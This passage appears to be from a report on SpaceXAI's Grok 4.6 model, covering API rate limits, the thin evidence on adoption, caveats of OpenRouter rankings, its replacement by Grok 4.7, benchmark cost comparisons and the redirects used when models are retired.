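SpaceXAI lists a limit of 50 million tokens a minute for its own API, about 266 times Google's input quota of 188,000. Google customers can usually ask for more. General availability doesn't guarantee a high quota, since Google lists 540,000 input tokens a minute for Grok 4.3, a preview model.

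### How much people used it

These listings show that businesses could use Grok 4.6, but there is very little public evidence of how many did. Neither SpaceXAI nor the three cloud companies appear to have published customer numbers or token volumes for the model. Launch-day figures for caching and average prices on OpenRouter show that some developers were paying for it from the start, and the Ruby on Rails community asked for it specifically.

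OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process, which is an imperfect measure of popularity. The ranking excludes requests that users keep private, and it covers only OpenRouter traffic, so direct use of Bedrock, Google Cloud or Foundry doesn't count. Counting tokens also favours models used for agents, because one AA-Briefcase task uses about 5.5 million input tokens, as many as 5,500 chatbot exchanges of 1,000 tokens each.

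OpenRouter's customers may not be typical either. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund reports that Chinese open-source models had grown to more than half of OpenRouter's usage by mid-2026. Those models are cheap, so a model's rank there may reflect the choices of cost-conscious developers more than those of large companies.

### Replacement by Grok 4.7

On 21 September, SpaceXAI replaced Grok 4.6 with Grok 4.7 as its flagship model. It offered Grok 4.7 at the same price per token in Cursor, Grok Build and the API, and through gateways and cloud platforms.

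Developers could still call Grok 4.6 after that. AWS's *xAI*, a list of SpaceXAI's models on Bedrock, includes it alongside Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.3. SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have announced a retirement date for Grok 4.6.

Cost is one reason to keep using Grok 4.6. On CursorBench 4.1, it scored 41.3% at high effort for $4.28 per task, while Grok 4.7 scored 48.6% at xhigh effort for $10.19. The effort setting probably explains only a small part of the cost difference, because moving from high to xhigh raised Grok 4.6's cost by just 17% on CursorBench 4.0. Grok 4.7 also takes more steps per task (110). A company whose routine jobs already succeed with Grok 4.6 may have little reason to pay for the extra steps.

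Users may not notice at first when SpaceXAI retires Grok 4.6. When it retired several older models on 15 May, it redirected requests for them to Grok 4.3, according to xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. Customers' programs kept running, but with a different model at a different price. A company that relies on Grok 4.6 should watch for a retirement notice and test the replacement before the switch.
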